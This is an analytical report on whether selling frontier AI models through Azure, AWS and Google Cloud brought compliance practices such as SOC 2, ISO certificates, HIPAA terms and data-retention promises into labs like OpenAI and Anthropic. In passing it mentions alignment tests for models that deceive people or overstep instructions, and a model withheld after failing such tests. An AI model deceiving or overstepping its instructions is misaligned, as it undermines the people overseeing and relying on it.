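# Did selling through enterprise clouds bring a compliance culture into frontier AI labs?

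## How frontier models are sold through clouds, and what compliance means there

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell to businesses both directly and through Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, the three large cloud companies that rent out computing power and software. Enterprise cloud distribution means selling access to a lab's models through one of these clouds, under the cloud company's billing, contracts and controls.

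The clouds have spent years selling to banks, hospitals and government agencies, which expect audit reports, promises about their data and detailed contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic began as research organizations with little of this, but had a good deal of it by 2026. The clouds may have caused this change, but direct customers, regulators or the labs' own convictions could also have done so. It is also an open question whether the compliance work did anything to protect against severe risks from AI, or drew attention away from them. Much depends on who runs the model, who signs the contract, who can read what the customer types and who sends the bill.

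### Why buy through a cloud

The customer sends a prompt over the network to a server, which runs the model and sends back an output. Running the model this way is called inference. The customer never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the lab keeps them on guarded servers, either its own or a cloud company's.

Large organizations often like to buy a lab's models through a cloud provider because they have already committed to spending a set amount with that provider, and what they spend on the models can count toward the total. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, told Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, that the cloud providers have "committed customers with large budgets".

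Buyers also avoid most or all of a security review. When Amazon (2026) announced that it would sell OpenAI's models, it told customers that their existing access controls, encryption and logging would apply, with "no new security model to learn".

### Three selling arrangements

The cloud company may run the model itself, as AWS does on Amazon Bedrock, a service with more than a hundred models from many developers. AWS operates the servers, bills the customer and acts as data processor, the privacy-law term for a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. AWS says it does not share Bedrock customers' data with Anthropic or any third party. Microsoft sells a class of models labelled "Direct from Azure" under a single Microsoft licence. One of these is an xAI model, listed in Microsoft's catalogue as *grok-4-20-reasoning*. Google has a similar service for Claude, Anthropic's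 family of models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google operates that service, invoices for it, governs how data is handled and decides when old versions are retired.

Alternatively, the lab runs the model and the cloud handles the purchase. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes one such service, in which AWS checks the customer's identity and collects the money, while Anthropic operates the service and processes the prompts. The customer signs up in the AWS console but accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. Claude is sold the same way in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue and toolkit for AI models. Microsoft names Anthropic as the operator, the data processor and the party responsible for the service's reliability, and the charges appear on the customer's Azure bill (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). OpenAI began selling ChatGPT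 Enterprise, its chat product for companies, this way on 9 November 2026. In *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*, OpenAI promises AWS customers the same features as direct customers, released at the same time.

The simplest way to buy access to a frontier model is directly from the lab. The customer opens an account, accepts the lab's terms, sends prompts to the lab's service and pays the lab's invoice. The lab may well rent its servers from a cloud company, but the customer does not deal with that company.

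| | Cloud runs the model | Lab runs it, cloud bills for it | Direct purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Claude in Amazon Bedrock; Grok on Azure | Claude Platform on AWS; Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Claude API; ChatGPT Enterprise bought from OpenAI |
| Operator | Cloud company | Lab | Lab |
| Who processes prompts | Cloud company | Lab | Lab |
| Main contract | Cloud's terms, sometimes with the lab's added | Lab's terms, accepted through the cloud | Lab's terms |
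| Who bills | Cloud company | Cloud company | Lab |

Anthropic can operate a service that runs on a cloud provider's machines. For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Claude Platform on AWS runs on AWS infrastructure, but Anthropic still operates it. In Foundry, the customer chooses between "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", and Anthropic operates the service either way. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, only under "Hosted on Anthropic". With Azure hosting, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure infrastructure, where Anthropic can review it.

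Some buyers care a great deal about who processes their data. InfoQ (2026) quoted an anonymous practitioner on Reddit who said a client, a large Dutch bank, would not allow Anthropic's models through Microsoft Foundry. The discussion was about Anthropic's role as data processor and the lack of a European data zone. This is a single unverified anecdote, but the objection is natural for a bank that has approved Microsoft and then finds that Anthropic also processes its data.

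Audit coverage for the same Claude model also depends on who operates the service. AWS warns that its certifications and audit reports do not extend to Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs, and that customers must do their own checking. It directs buyers who need that coverage to Bedrock. New Claude features often reach the Anthropic-run service sooner, so Bedrock customers may have to wait for them.

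When a cloud company runs the model, its own certificates can satisfy the buyer, and the lab may need fewer of its own. Selling through Bedrock could in principle have let Anthropic postpone its own compliance work, which complicates the idea that the labs learned compliance from the clouds. A lab probably faces more pressure to strengthen its own controls when it operates the service itself, or when a cloud company insists on inspecting it as a supplier.

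### The main deals

Labs' models reached the clouds in this order:

- **2021:** Microsoft introduced Azure OpenAI Service, through which its cloud customers could use OpenAI's models.
- **2023:** Amazon brought Claude to Bedrock. On 29 August Google said that Claude 2 would come to its cloud as well, as reported in Data Center Knowledge's *Google To Add AI Models From Meta, Anthropic to Its Cloud Platform* (2023). This was a "pre-announcement", according to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud Expands Vertex AI Platform With New Models and Upgrades*, so the date marks a promise and not yet a working service.
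- **2025:** Microsoft added Claude to Foundry. General availability came in 2026.
- **27 April 2026:** Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement and ended Microsoft's exclusive licence, a change that Directions on Microsoft (2026) dates to that day.
- **28 April 2026:** Amazon opened a limited preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock. A wider rollout began in June, and the GPT-5.6 models became generally available on 9 July.
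- **21 October 2026:** OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud, where they started in private preview for selected customers.
- **22 October 2026:** Anthropic made its self-operated version of Claude generally available on Google Cloud, beside the version that Google runs.

If selling through a cloud shaped OpenAI's habits before 2026, that cloud was almost certainly Azure. The Decoder's *Google expands cloud AI offering with Meta, Anthropic and PaLM update* noted in 2023 that Microsoft was the only large cloud provider with OpenAI's GPT models. Amazon moved to sell OpenAI's models the day after Microsoft's exclusivity ended in 2026, and its cloud chief, Matt Garman, said customers had wanted them "for a really long time" (Bloomberg, *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity*, 2026). Microsoft says it is still OpenAI's primary cloud partner and that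 OpenAI's products will ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Anthropic, by contrast, dealt with two clouds from early on.

The labs and cloud companies also have investment and computing deals. *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon said in 2026 it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Anthropic has committed $100 billion to secure AWS capacity. A lab that adopts a control to please a cloud company may therefore be trying to protect its funding or computing supply more than its sales through that cloud.

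Reliable figures for the share of the labs' revenue that comes through clouds are hard to find, and the public claims are about growth. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its models, which had been on Bedrock for less than six months, had grown faster there than any other provider's. It gave no dollar amount, and sales that start from zero can grow fast and still be a small share of revenue.

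### The four instruments of compliance

Certifications are outside checks on how a company manages itself. American business buyers most often ask for SOC 2, which is technically a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's chosen controls meet criteria such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, often several months, and so is harder to pass with last-minute fixes. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is a newer one for managing AI systems; companies can be certified to either. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorizing cloud services for federal use, at Low, Moderate or High level. Each authorization applies only to a defined set of systems, called its boundary, and doesn't cover services outside it. Health data falls under HIPAA,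 the American health privacy law. The government issues no HIPAA certificate, so vendors call a service "eligible" when they are willing to take on the law's obligations for it by contract.

Data promises cover what happens to prompts and outputs. A common one is that the vendor will not train models on them. Amazon makes this promise for OpenAI's models on Bedrock and adds that customers need not share data with OpenAI. Other promises fix the country where the data is processed. The strictest is zero data retention (ZDR), under which nobody stores prompts or outputs after the service has answered the request. Anthropic grants ZDR only on request for its AWS platform, and for OpenAI's models on Google Cloud it was still "coming soon" at the October launch, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). Anthropic also retains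 data by default for Covered Models, a category it has had since June 2026 for models capable enough to need extra safeguards.

Developers document a model's abilities, limits and safety tests in a model card or system card. Cloud companies also write their own documentation, which can be blunt. In its catalogue entry for Grok 4.20, Microsoft reports that its evaluations found the model "less safe than other models" in the same range, with a higher risk of harmful content and of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

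Use policies are the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with a model. Microsoft calls its version a code of conduct. These policies can also require technical safeguards. Customers who deploy Grok 4.20 on Azure, for example, must both give the model safety instructions and use Microsoft's content filter. When a lab's policy differs from a cloud's, determining which one binds the customer takes some legal work.

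### Certificates and compliance culture

A company can have all these documents and still lack a compliance culture, which here means staff, documented controls and outside audits that constrain its decisions. A lab could hire a small team to collect evidence for the annual audit, pass it, and make all its decisions about launches and access in meetings the team doesn't attend. Its SOC 2 report would be genuine, and customers could learn from it, for example, that the lab disables departing employees' accounts. But the audit would have changed little about how the lab behaves.

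Evidence of a compliance culture would include a launch delayed by a missing control, an executive whose request for access was refused, or an audit finding that led to spending. Outsiders rarely see such things, but they can see certificates, so in public argument people tend to treat certificates as evidence of the culture. This can lead them to underestimate a lab's culture as well as overestimate it, since a lab may have run strict internal controls for years before any customer made it pay an auditor to document them.

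### Frontier safety is a different job

Frontier safety practice is a lab's work to prevent severe harm from its most capable models. In dangerous-capability tests, staff check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. In alignment tests, they check whether a model deceives people or oversteps its instructions. They also protect model weights from theft, monitor traffic for misuse and advise on whether to release a model. Several labs have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Since 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviews frontier models before release.

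Compliance mostly protects the customer from the vendor. A bank, for example, wants to know that its records will not leak and that somebody will pay if they do. Frontier safety mostly protects people outside the contract, and the customer may be the source of the danger. The difference is clearest in misuse monitoring, the automated or human review of model traffic to find harmful use. This review requires reading the traffic, but a customer with a strict data promise has paid to keep it from being read.

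Daybreak Red and Daybreak Blue, which Amazon announced in August 2026, show how protecting customers' privacy can make misuse harder to catch. They give eligible Bedrock customers access to OpenAI models for cybersecurity work, and Amazon says the design prevents anyone from accessing customers' prompts or outputs. Security teams have good reason to want this because their prompts may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in their own systems. But it also leaves little room for anyone to review suspicious traffic, so more of the protection has to come from vetting customers beforehand. When Google runs Claude for customers, Anthropic recommends that they keep at least thirty days of their own logs, partly to investigate possible misuse. Those logs can help a customer identify a rogue employee, but they are of little use when the customer itself is responsible.

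Compliance work for customers overlaps with protecting model weights from theft. A cloud provider that runs a model must hold its weights, so the security of the provider's servers is part of the lab's defence. Passwords, access logs and background checks serve both purposes, though an auditor checking them for a customer may not be considering theft by a foreign intelligence service.

Release decisions are less closely tied to audits. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Reuters, it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported reason was OpenAI's own testing, not an audit or a customer's contract. The decision affected cloud offerings a few weeks later, when Google's preview offered the older GPT-6 Astra alongside the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Digital Matters attributed the mismatched version numbers to the withdrawal.

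### A hospital buys a model

An American hospital that keeps its records on AWS might want a model to summarize doctors' notes. Its security office would first send the vendor a questionnaire, perhaps two hundred lines long, asking who can log in to the servers, whether stored data is encrypted, and when the vendor last tested its defences. Vendors answer many of these questions by attaching a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. If the hospital chooses Claude in Bedrock, these documents come from AWS, and the security office may already have them on file. If it chooses Claude Platform on AWS for the newer features, the AWS documents don't apply, and the office has to start the review again with Anthropic.

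The privacy officer and the lawyers take over. They need a HIPAA contract with the company that processes the notes, and which company that is again depends on the operator. They ask for a promise that nobody will train models on patient records and for processing within the United States, and they may ask for zero data retention. By now the choice of arrangement has probably narrowed to Bedrock, because AWS and Anthropic both send buyers with HIPAA requirements there.

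Next a clinical committee wants to know whether the summaries will be right. It reads the system card for the model's known weaknesses, but much of the document concerns cyberattacks, weapons and deception rather than the accuracy of summaries. The hospital has to do the more useful testing itself. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*, a guide for customers of the rival cloud, says that errors do more harm in a summary of doctors' notes than in a summary of online articles. Microsoft advises customers to assess the likely harms, measure how often they occur, release the system to a few people first and have a plan for switching it off. It also recommends that users review and edit outputs before accepting them, which in a hospital means a doctor checking the summary against the notes.

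The use policy comes up last and gets the least attention. A lawyer checks whether it permits medical use and whether it requires a qualified person to review the output, and someone with authority over the AWS account accepts the terms.

An engineer then sets up permissions and logging, and sends the first prompt, an old discharge note with the patient's name removed. AWS's servers run Claude and return a summary. The charge goes onto the hospital's AWS bill. If the service works as AWS describes, Anthropic never sees the note.

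## The main answers, and what each predicts

People seldom argue about this question directly. Lab executives, cloud companies, safety researchers and security analysts have each asserted part of an answer, usually while arguing about something else. Together, these give four positions. The first is that labs picked up compliance from the clouds and put it to good use against severe risks. The second is that they picked it up but spent the effort on other things. The third is that they got it from somewhere else. The fourth is that they left compliance to the clouds, and later made the clouds accept some of the labs' own rules.

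### Why a lab might copy a cloud

In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that three kinds of pressure make organizations in a new field increasingly alike. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organizations that control something one needs, such as money. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes through the professions, as people with similar training change employers and take their methods with them. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, traces the paper to observations like one Powell made at Yale's school of management in 1979, when he noticed students changing from bright clothes into white shirts and navy jackets before interviews with consulting firms.

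One of their examples was WNET, a public television station in New York that relied on government money. When the Reagan administration cut that money, the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to look like any other broadcaster.

All three pressures could act on an AI lab. A cloud company could refuse to list a model until the lab passed a security review. A lab that had never sold to banks could copy a company that had done so many times. It could also hire security managers from Microsoft or Amazon, and they would set up what they had run there.

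The labs depended on the clouds. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition and consumer regulator, put reported investment at $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. In return, the labs had promised to spend billions on their partners' clouds. At least one agreement let a cloud's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one in effect stopped the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the partner's cloud had it. At least one allowed employees of each company to work inside the other, which can also spread working habits. The FTC staff were studying competition, and although they found that the clouds had leverage, other evidence is needed to show that any of them used it to ask for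 an audit.

DiMaggio and Powell expected an organization to resemble a supplier most when it depends heavily on that one supplier. Microsoft's was the only large cloud that sold OpenAI's models until 2026, so by this reasoning OpenAI should have come to resemble Microsoft more than Anthropic came to resemble Amazon or Google.

They did not think that becoming more alike necessarily made organizations better at their work, so evidence that the labs copied the cloud providers would not show that the copying helped. Any resemblance may also have a more ordinary explanation. Companies that sell to the same banks get the same demands, and sensible managers may meet them in the same way without copying anybody.

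### Imported and useful

Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, puts Anthropic's staff at fewer than 200 in late 2023. In a research group of that size, people tend to know one another, share access freely and write little down. A cloud company that is about to offer the group's model to banks may want tighter access and better records, so it sends a security questionnaire much like one a hospital would send. The lab has to hire people and build systems before it can answer, and if an auditor comes back every year, it has to keep those systems working.

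Later, the lab decides that its models are capable enough to attract serious thieves, or that some customers may be working on weapons. To protect the weights, it needs a list of who can access them and a log of what those people did. To monitor misuse, it needs stored traffic, rules about who may read it, and someone to act on what reviewers find. The lab already has much of this because a buyer wanted it. A lab without cloud customers would have to start from nothing, probably in a hurry.

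Microsoft comes closest to holding this view. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, it wrote that it and OpenAI had established their Deployment Safety Board's processes in 2021, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments mandating the same". Staff prepared papers for the board using Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI products, along with OpenAI's experience. If that account is right, a frontier lab was using a cloud company's rules in its release process years before any government asked for this.

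Microsoft described its own work as building on OpenAI's "leading model development practices", and did not claim to have taught OpenAI safety. A joint board that reviews models is also quite different from a SOC 2 report. The larger claim, that labs built their frontier safeguards on ordinary audited controls, is a reconstruction with no named proponent.

It does get some support from research on auditing. Homewood, Williams and colleagues considered what would happen if outsiders checked whether labs follow their own safety policies, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). They cite findings that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. They were writing about reviews of safety frameworks, but a lab that has been through several security audits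 might well find such a review easier, because its staff would know how to keep evidence and would be used to outsiders asking for it.

The argument depends heavily on safety teams having reused compliance work. If a lab's safety team built its own access lists and logs without using anything the auditors had reviewed, then the compliance work came first but didn't help the safety team.

### Imported but beside the point

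Even if the history above is correct, the compliance culture could have almost no value for safety. A lab under pressure from auditors and buyers gets good at producing evidence for them, but it may be no better at finding out whether its model can help someone make a pathogen or whether the model deceives the people testing it.

Safety researchers have made several of the points this view relies on. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, since a reviewer may correctly find that a lab followed its safety framework even though the framework would not contain the danger. They also doubt that most available reviewers know enough. The big accounting firms may have very limited expertise in frontier AI, and the specialist firms that audit against ISO 42001 mostly know "downstream applications" (products that other companies build on a model) and know less about the models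 themselves. Reviewers have a commercial reason to keep large clients happy. Where a lab's commitments are vague enough, checking them can become box-ticking and create a false sense of security.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes much deeper outside scrutiny of labs, argues that nobody can now confidently confirm that AI companies' safety and security claims are accurate. It says outsiders have to take the companies at their word or rely on "unreliable signals", including third-party assessments based on very little information.

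A buyer's concerns can leave out the security of model weights. RAND, an American research organization, studied what it would take to protect weights from a range of attackers, and concluded that rapid progress in AI would require large investments starting immediately. A hospital has little reason to demand those investments, since a thief could copy the weights without touching its patient records.

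None of these researchers blames the clouds, and Homewood and colleagues favour compliance reviews, with safeguards against the problems they list. The full argument, that labs learned from the clouds to satisfy auditors and therefore neglected severe risks, is again this report's reconstruction.

This answer has a mild form and a harsh one. In the mild form, the certificates are harmless. Salespeople wanted them, a separate team got them, and the safety researchers hardly noticed. In the harsh form, compliance hindered the safety work. It may have taken up engineers' and managers' time, which Homewood and colleagues list among the burdens of a review. It may also have left the lab with promises to customers, such as a promise to store nothing, that later got in the way of a safeguard. Organization researchers have written a lot about controls that companies adopt for show, and much of that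 work would fit either form.

### Not imported

If OpenAI and Anthropic had never sold models through a cloud, a bank buying directly from either would still have sent a security questionnaire, and privacy regulators would still have had authority over personal data. The White House would still have asked for voluntary commitments in July 2023, and the British government would still have asked companies that autumn to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Microsoft described the joint board in its reply to the British request.

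Anthropic's executives have given a version of this account for years. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that many of the company's early customers were "enterprises that care a lot" about models not behaving unpredictably or making facts up. Two years later he told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability". Kate Jensen, who had run sales and partnerships, told Kahn that many customers preferred Claude because they trusted it to do what they asked. Nick Johnston of Salesforce, a business software company, told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company toward Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure.

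Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has put the point most strongly. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published, she said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, that businesses are rightly averse to risk, and that "it's actually really good for business to be safe". She said the aims of safety and business success were completely aligned until recently.

Executives benefit from saying that safety sells, and much of the safety they describe is reliability. A customer who wants fewer invented facts may not care whether the vendor tests its models for bioweapons risks. Kahn also reports that Claude won business customers largely by doing better at tasks they cared about, especially coding. That would explain the sales, but not where the audits came from.

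The labs' own convictions are another possible source. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei worried while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety. He later spoke of a "race to the top", in which a lab binds itself to stricter practices and its competitors feel pressure to match them. This resembles the copying DiMaggio and Powell describe, but here the labs copy one another and the clouds play no part. When Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO 42001 certificate, it wrote that the certificate "builds on our existing work" and named its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. Anthropic also wrote that it hoped to reassure "our partners and the public", and "partners" could be stretched to include cloud companies.

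A lab's convictions sometimes conflict with what its customers want. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with its safety work. His sister gave the example of a class of models that customers wanted but Anthropic held back because of the danger of cyberattacks. These remarks suggest that buyers were willing to pay for some safety measures and that Anthropic imposed others on itself at a commercial cost. Customer demand and conviction could each produce a compliance culture without enterprise clouds, but they would lead to different measures.

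No one seems to have argued the whole case, from customers through regulators to convictions, so it too is a reconstruction. Its weakest point may be the category of "direct" customers. Kahn writes that Anthropic's partnership with Amazon helped bring it business, and names Figma, a design software company, as one of many customers whose relationship with Claude benefited. If a bank finds Claude through Bedrock and then demands an audit report from Anthropic, the demand could be attributed to either the bank or the cloud. The answer depends on whether the bank would have come to Anthropic anyway, perhaps a year later, and asked for the same thing.

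### Outsourced, or reversed

A small lab could also leave this paperwork to the cloud company that runs its model, while its own staff kept working on research. Selling through enterprise clouds would then have delayed a compliance culture at the labs.

Microsoft's marketing gives some support to this reading. The FTC staff quote a page from November 2024 on which Microsoft offered OpenAI's models with "the security and enterprise promise of Azure", including private networking and content filtering. The pitch works only if buyers think Azure adds something they would not get from OpenAI. But Microsoft was not describing how OpenAI ran its own affairs, so it is only an inference that OpenAI did less compliance work as a result.

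An analyst at Securosis, a security research firm, more clearly holds the reversed version. Anthropic's retention rule for Covered Models applied even on Bedrock, where Anthropic previously had no access to prompts. In June 2026 the analyst was furious with AWS for allowing this, writing that "Bedrock's neutrality was the product" and "the broker is now a passthrough". The analyst attributed the rule to Anthropic: "This is Anthropic's requirement, not AWS's." The analyst also accepted that Anthropic might need the data to catch new attacks, as it claimed.

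Dependence can also explain this. A lab that needs a cloud's money and customers has to accept the cloud's rules. If the lab later has a model that every cloud wants to sell, the cloud has more to lose by refusing. The Securosis analyst thought AWS had rushed the launch to avoid looking left behind. Outsourcing could therefore describe a lab while it is too small to do its own compliance work, and reversal could describe the same lab once it is important enough to change the cloud's.

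### What would tell them apart

The answers differ in what they predict about the order of events, labs that do not sell through clouds, and what happens when a buyer's demand conflicts with a safeguard.

| If controls were... | Order of events | Labs outside the clouds | Buyer's demand against a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported and useful | Controls arrive around the time of a cloud deal; frontier safeguards come later and reuse them | Fewer audited controls, weaker frontier safeguards | The safeguard survives in a form that buyers and auditors can accept |
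| Imported but beside the point | Controls arrive around the time of a cloud deal; frontier safeguards keep their own timetable, or slip | Fewer certificates, frontier safeguards no worse | The safeguard gives way |
| Not imported | Controls come before any cloud deal, or follow direct customers, laws and government commitments | Much the same certificates, if they sell to businesses | Same outcome for direct and cloud customers |
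| Outsourced | The lab's own certificates come late, when it starts to run services for businesses itself | More certificates of their own, and earlier | The cloud's rule holds on the cloud's service |
| Reversed | The lab sets a rule, then the cloud changes its terms | No clear difference | The buyer and the cloud give way |

A certificate issued after a lab began negotiating with a cloud doesn't show that the cloud prompted it. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period of months, so a lab that publishes one a few weeks after a cloud deal must have started before the deal. It may have been preparing for the cloud's review, or for a bank's. A certificate issued well before the first negotiations would be evidence against the view that the clouds brought in the compliance culture. Showing that a cloud required a control would take a contract clause, a published rule for suppliers, or a manager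 at the lab who says that the cloud asked for it.

Useful comparisons between labs are scarce. Google DeepMind can't serve as a lab outside the clouds because its parent company owns one. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models, but they then appeared on Microsoft's platform too. Chinese labs work under different laws and sell to different customers. xAI may be more helpful because it reached the clouds later than OpenAI and Anthropic, so one can compare what it did before and after. One can also compare services from the same lab, such as Claude on Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS.

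To judge whether the imported controls were useful, one has to examine the safeguards themselves and check whether the people who guard the weights use the access system that auditors test, whether any commitment in a safety framework relies on certified controls, and whether an audit finding ever led a lab to fix something that mattered for severe risks. Dates and comparisons of certificates can't settle the question, because people who disagree about whether the controls were useful agree on how they arrived. If a lab had to build everything again for its frontier work, it got little from its certificates, however quickly it obtained them.

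Conflicts between buyers' demands and safeguards are more revealing, because someone has to give something up. Data retention is the clearest example. If the lab agrees to store nothing and adds no other check, it has weakened the safeguard to satisfy the buyer. If it keeps a limited record, strictly controls who may open it, and logs every access, compliance methods may have helped preserve the safeguard. If the lab refuses the buyer's demand and applies the same rule to its direct customers, it is probably following its own policy. If the cloud had promised its customers the opposite and rewrites that promise to get the model, the lab has changed the cloud's policy.

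## Did certifications and data promises follow the cloud deals?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's first audit reports and data promises date from roughly the time of their first cloud deals, as we would expect if the clouds brought compliance into the labs. But both companies were also starting to sell directly to large businesses in those years, which could explain the timing too. The dates of several of their first certificates are also not public.

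A lab usually posts its certificates on a trust portal, a website where customers can download audit reports. The portal lists what the lab holds now, but seldom when the lab first got it. In the table below, "by" a date means that the lab had the item on that date and may have had it earlier.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large cloud | Azure, 2021 | Amazon Bedrock, 2023 | Azure, May 2025 |
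| Later clouds | Bedrock, April 2026 (preview); Google Cloud, October 2026 (preview) | Google Cloud, announced August 2023; Microsoft Foundry, 2025 | No date found |
| SOC 2 report | Type 1 by March 2023; Type 2 by July 2023 | Has both types; no first date found | Claimed Type 2 in July 2025 |
| HIPAA agreements | By March 2023 | HIPAA option by July 2023 | None found |
| ISO 27001 | By July 2026; no first date found | Certified; no first date found | None found |
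| ISO 42001 | Certified; no first date found | January 2025 | None found |
| FedRAMP through a cloud | Microsoft's government cloud by November 2024; Bedrock at High, June 2026 | Google Cloud at High, April 2025; Bedrock at High, June 2025 | None found |
| FedRAMP for the lab's own product | Moderate, April 2026 | High, inside Palantir's boundary; no first date found | Seeking High in April 2026 |

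### The first audits

By the beginning of March 2023, OpenAI had a SOC 2 Type 1 report that covered only the security criteria. OpenAI told customers in its *API data usage policies* (2023) that an independent auditor had examined its API, the connection through which a customer's software sends prompts to a model. By mid-July, OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page described the API as Type 2 compliant, so the auditor's observation period must have begun in early 2023 or earlier.

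OpenAI may have learned compliance by selling through Azure or by selling directly to its own customers, and these dates fit both explanations equally well. It had sold access to its API since 2020, before Azure offered the models, and any of those API customers could have asked for an audit.

OpenAI's later audits mostly followed its own products. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, one SOC 2 report covers January to June 2025 and the next covers the twelve months to June 2026. Both cover security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. By July 2026, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) listed eight business products under its SOC 2 and ISO audits, and five of them were versions of ChatGPT. Companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise from OpenAI need an audit of it, while Azure customers, who rely on Microsoft's certificates, have little use for one. Some direct customers also pass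 the audits on. Salesforce, for example, offers OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* on its own compliance site to companies that accept OpenAI's confidentiality terms.

Anthropic's timeline is less well documented. The company lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and a HIPAA-ready configuration among its credentials, but doesn't say when it obtained each. The earliest useful date comes from *Anthropic Claude* (2023), a risk profile that the AI governance company Credo AI updated on 31 July 2023. By then Anthropic offered business customers a HIPAA option and deleted API data after 30 days. It did not train on business customers' prompts by default, although it could use conversations they had given feedback on.

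When Credo AI wrote this, Claude was already on Bedrock but not yet in Google's catalogue, so Anthropic made its data promises before the Google listing. It is unclear whether Anthropic also made them before its deal with Amazon.

Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate dates from 13 January 2025, but the timing is little help in judging whether the cloud deals led to it. The standard was published in 2023, so no lab could have been certified earlier, and by that year Anthropic had already started selling through Amazon. Schellman, an accredited certification body, issued the certificate, and Anthropic described itself as one of the first frontier labs to have one. OpenAI now has one too, according to its *Security & privacy* page. OpenAI's certificate isn't in the July 2026 list of audited products, perhaps because it is newer or because the list omits that standard.

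xAI ought to allow a better before-and-after comparison, because it came to the clouds so late. It claimed SOC 2 Type 2 compliance when it launched Grok 4, two months after Microsoft first listed its models. If the claim was accurate, the audit period had probably begun before the listing, perhaps while the two companies were negotiating. An undated copy of xAI's trust statement describes yearly penetration tests, access logs and tools to help customers comply with HIPAA. It names no SOC 2 report or ISO certificate, but refers customers to a separate portal for certifications.

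The other evidence about xAI comes from the company itself. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites ISO 42001 as a reference, which any company may do without hiring an auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows that the industry group published a security questionnaire for Grok in January 2026. Companies fill in this questionnaire themselves, mostly with yes or no. xAI may have certificates that it hasn't made public, but the public evidence shows fewer for it than for OpenAI or Anthropic, even after most of a year on Azure. A cloud listing evidently doesn't bring a full set of certificates, at least not quickly.

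### What OpenAI changed on 1 March 2023

Until 1 March 2023, OpenAI could use data that customers sent through its API to improve its models unless they opted out. From that date, it promised to do so only if they opted in, though it warned that it might already have used earlier data from customers who hadn't opted out.

OpenAI also promised to keep API data for only 30 days, to look for abuse, unless the law required it to keep the data longer. A limited number of its employees and outside contractors could read the data, and only to investigate suspected abuse. Businesses whose use carried little risk could ask OpenAI to store nothing, even for safety monitoring. The 30-day limit did not apply to files that customers uploaded to train a customized model, which OpenAI kept until the customer deleted them.

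Customers with an enterprise agreement and a suitable use could also sign a HIPAA contract. OpenAI offered European buyers a data processing addendum, the contract European privacy law requires when a supplier handles personal data for a company, but it processed and stored their data only in the United States. OpenAI now offers eligible customers storage in ten places, including Europe, Japan and India, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page.

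On the day of the change, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT's model to businesses through the API. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers* (Kahn, 2023) named Instacart and Shopify, which joined Snap among the first companies to announce products built on the model. A company like Instacart would be sending OpenAI its shoppers' questions, and almost certainly would not have wanted OpenAI to train on them. That day, OpenAI also stopped reviewing customers' apps before they launched.

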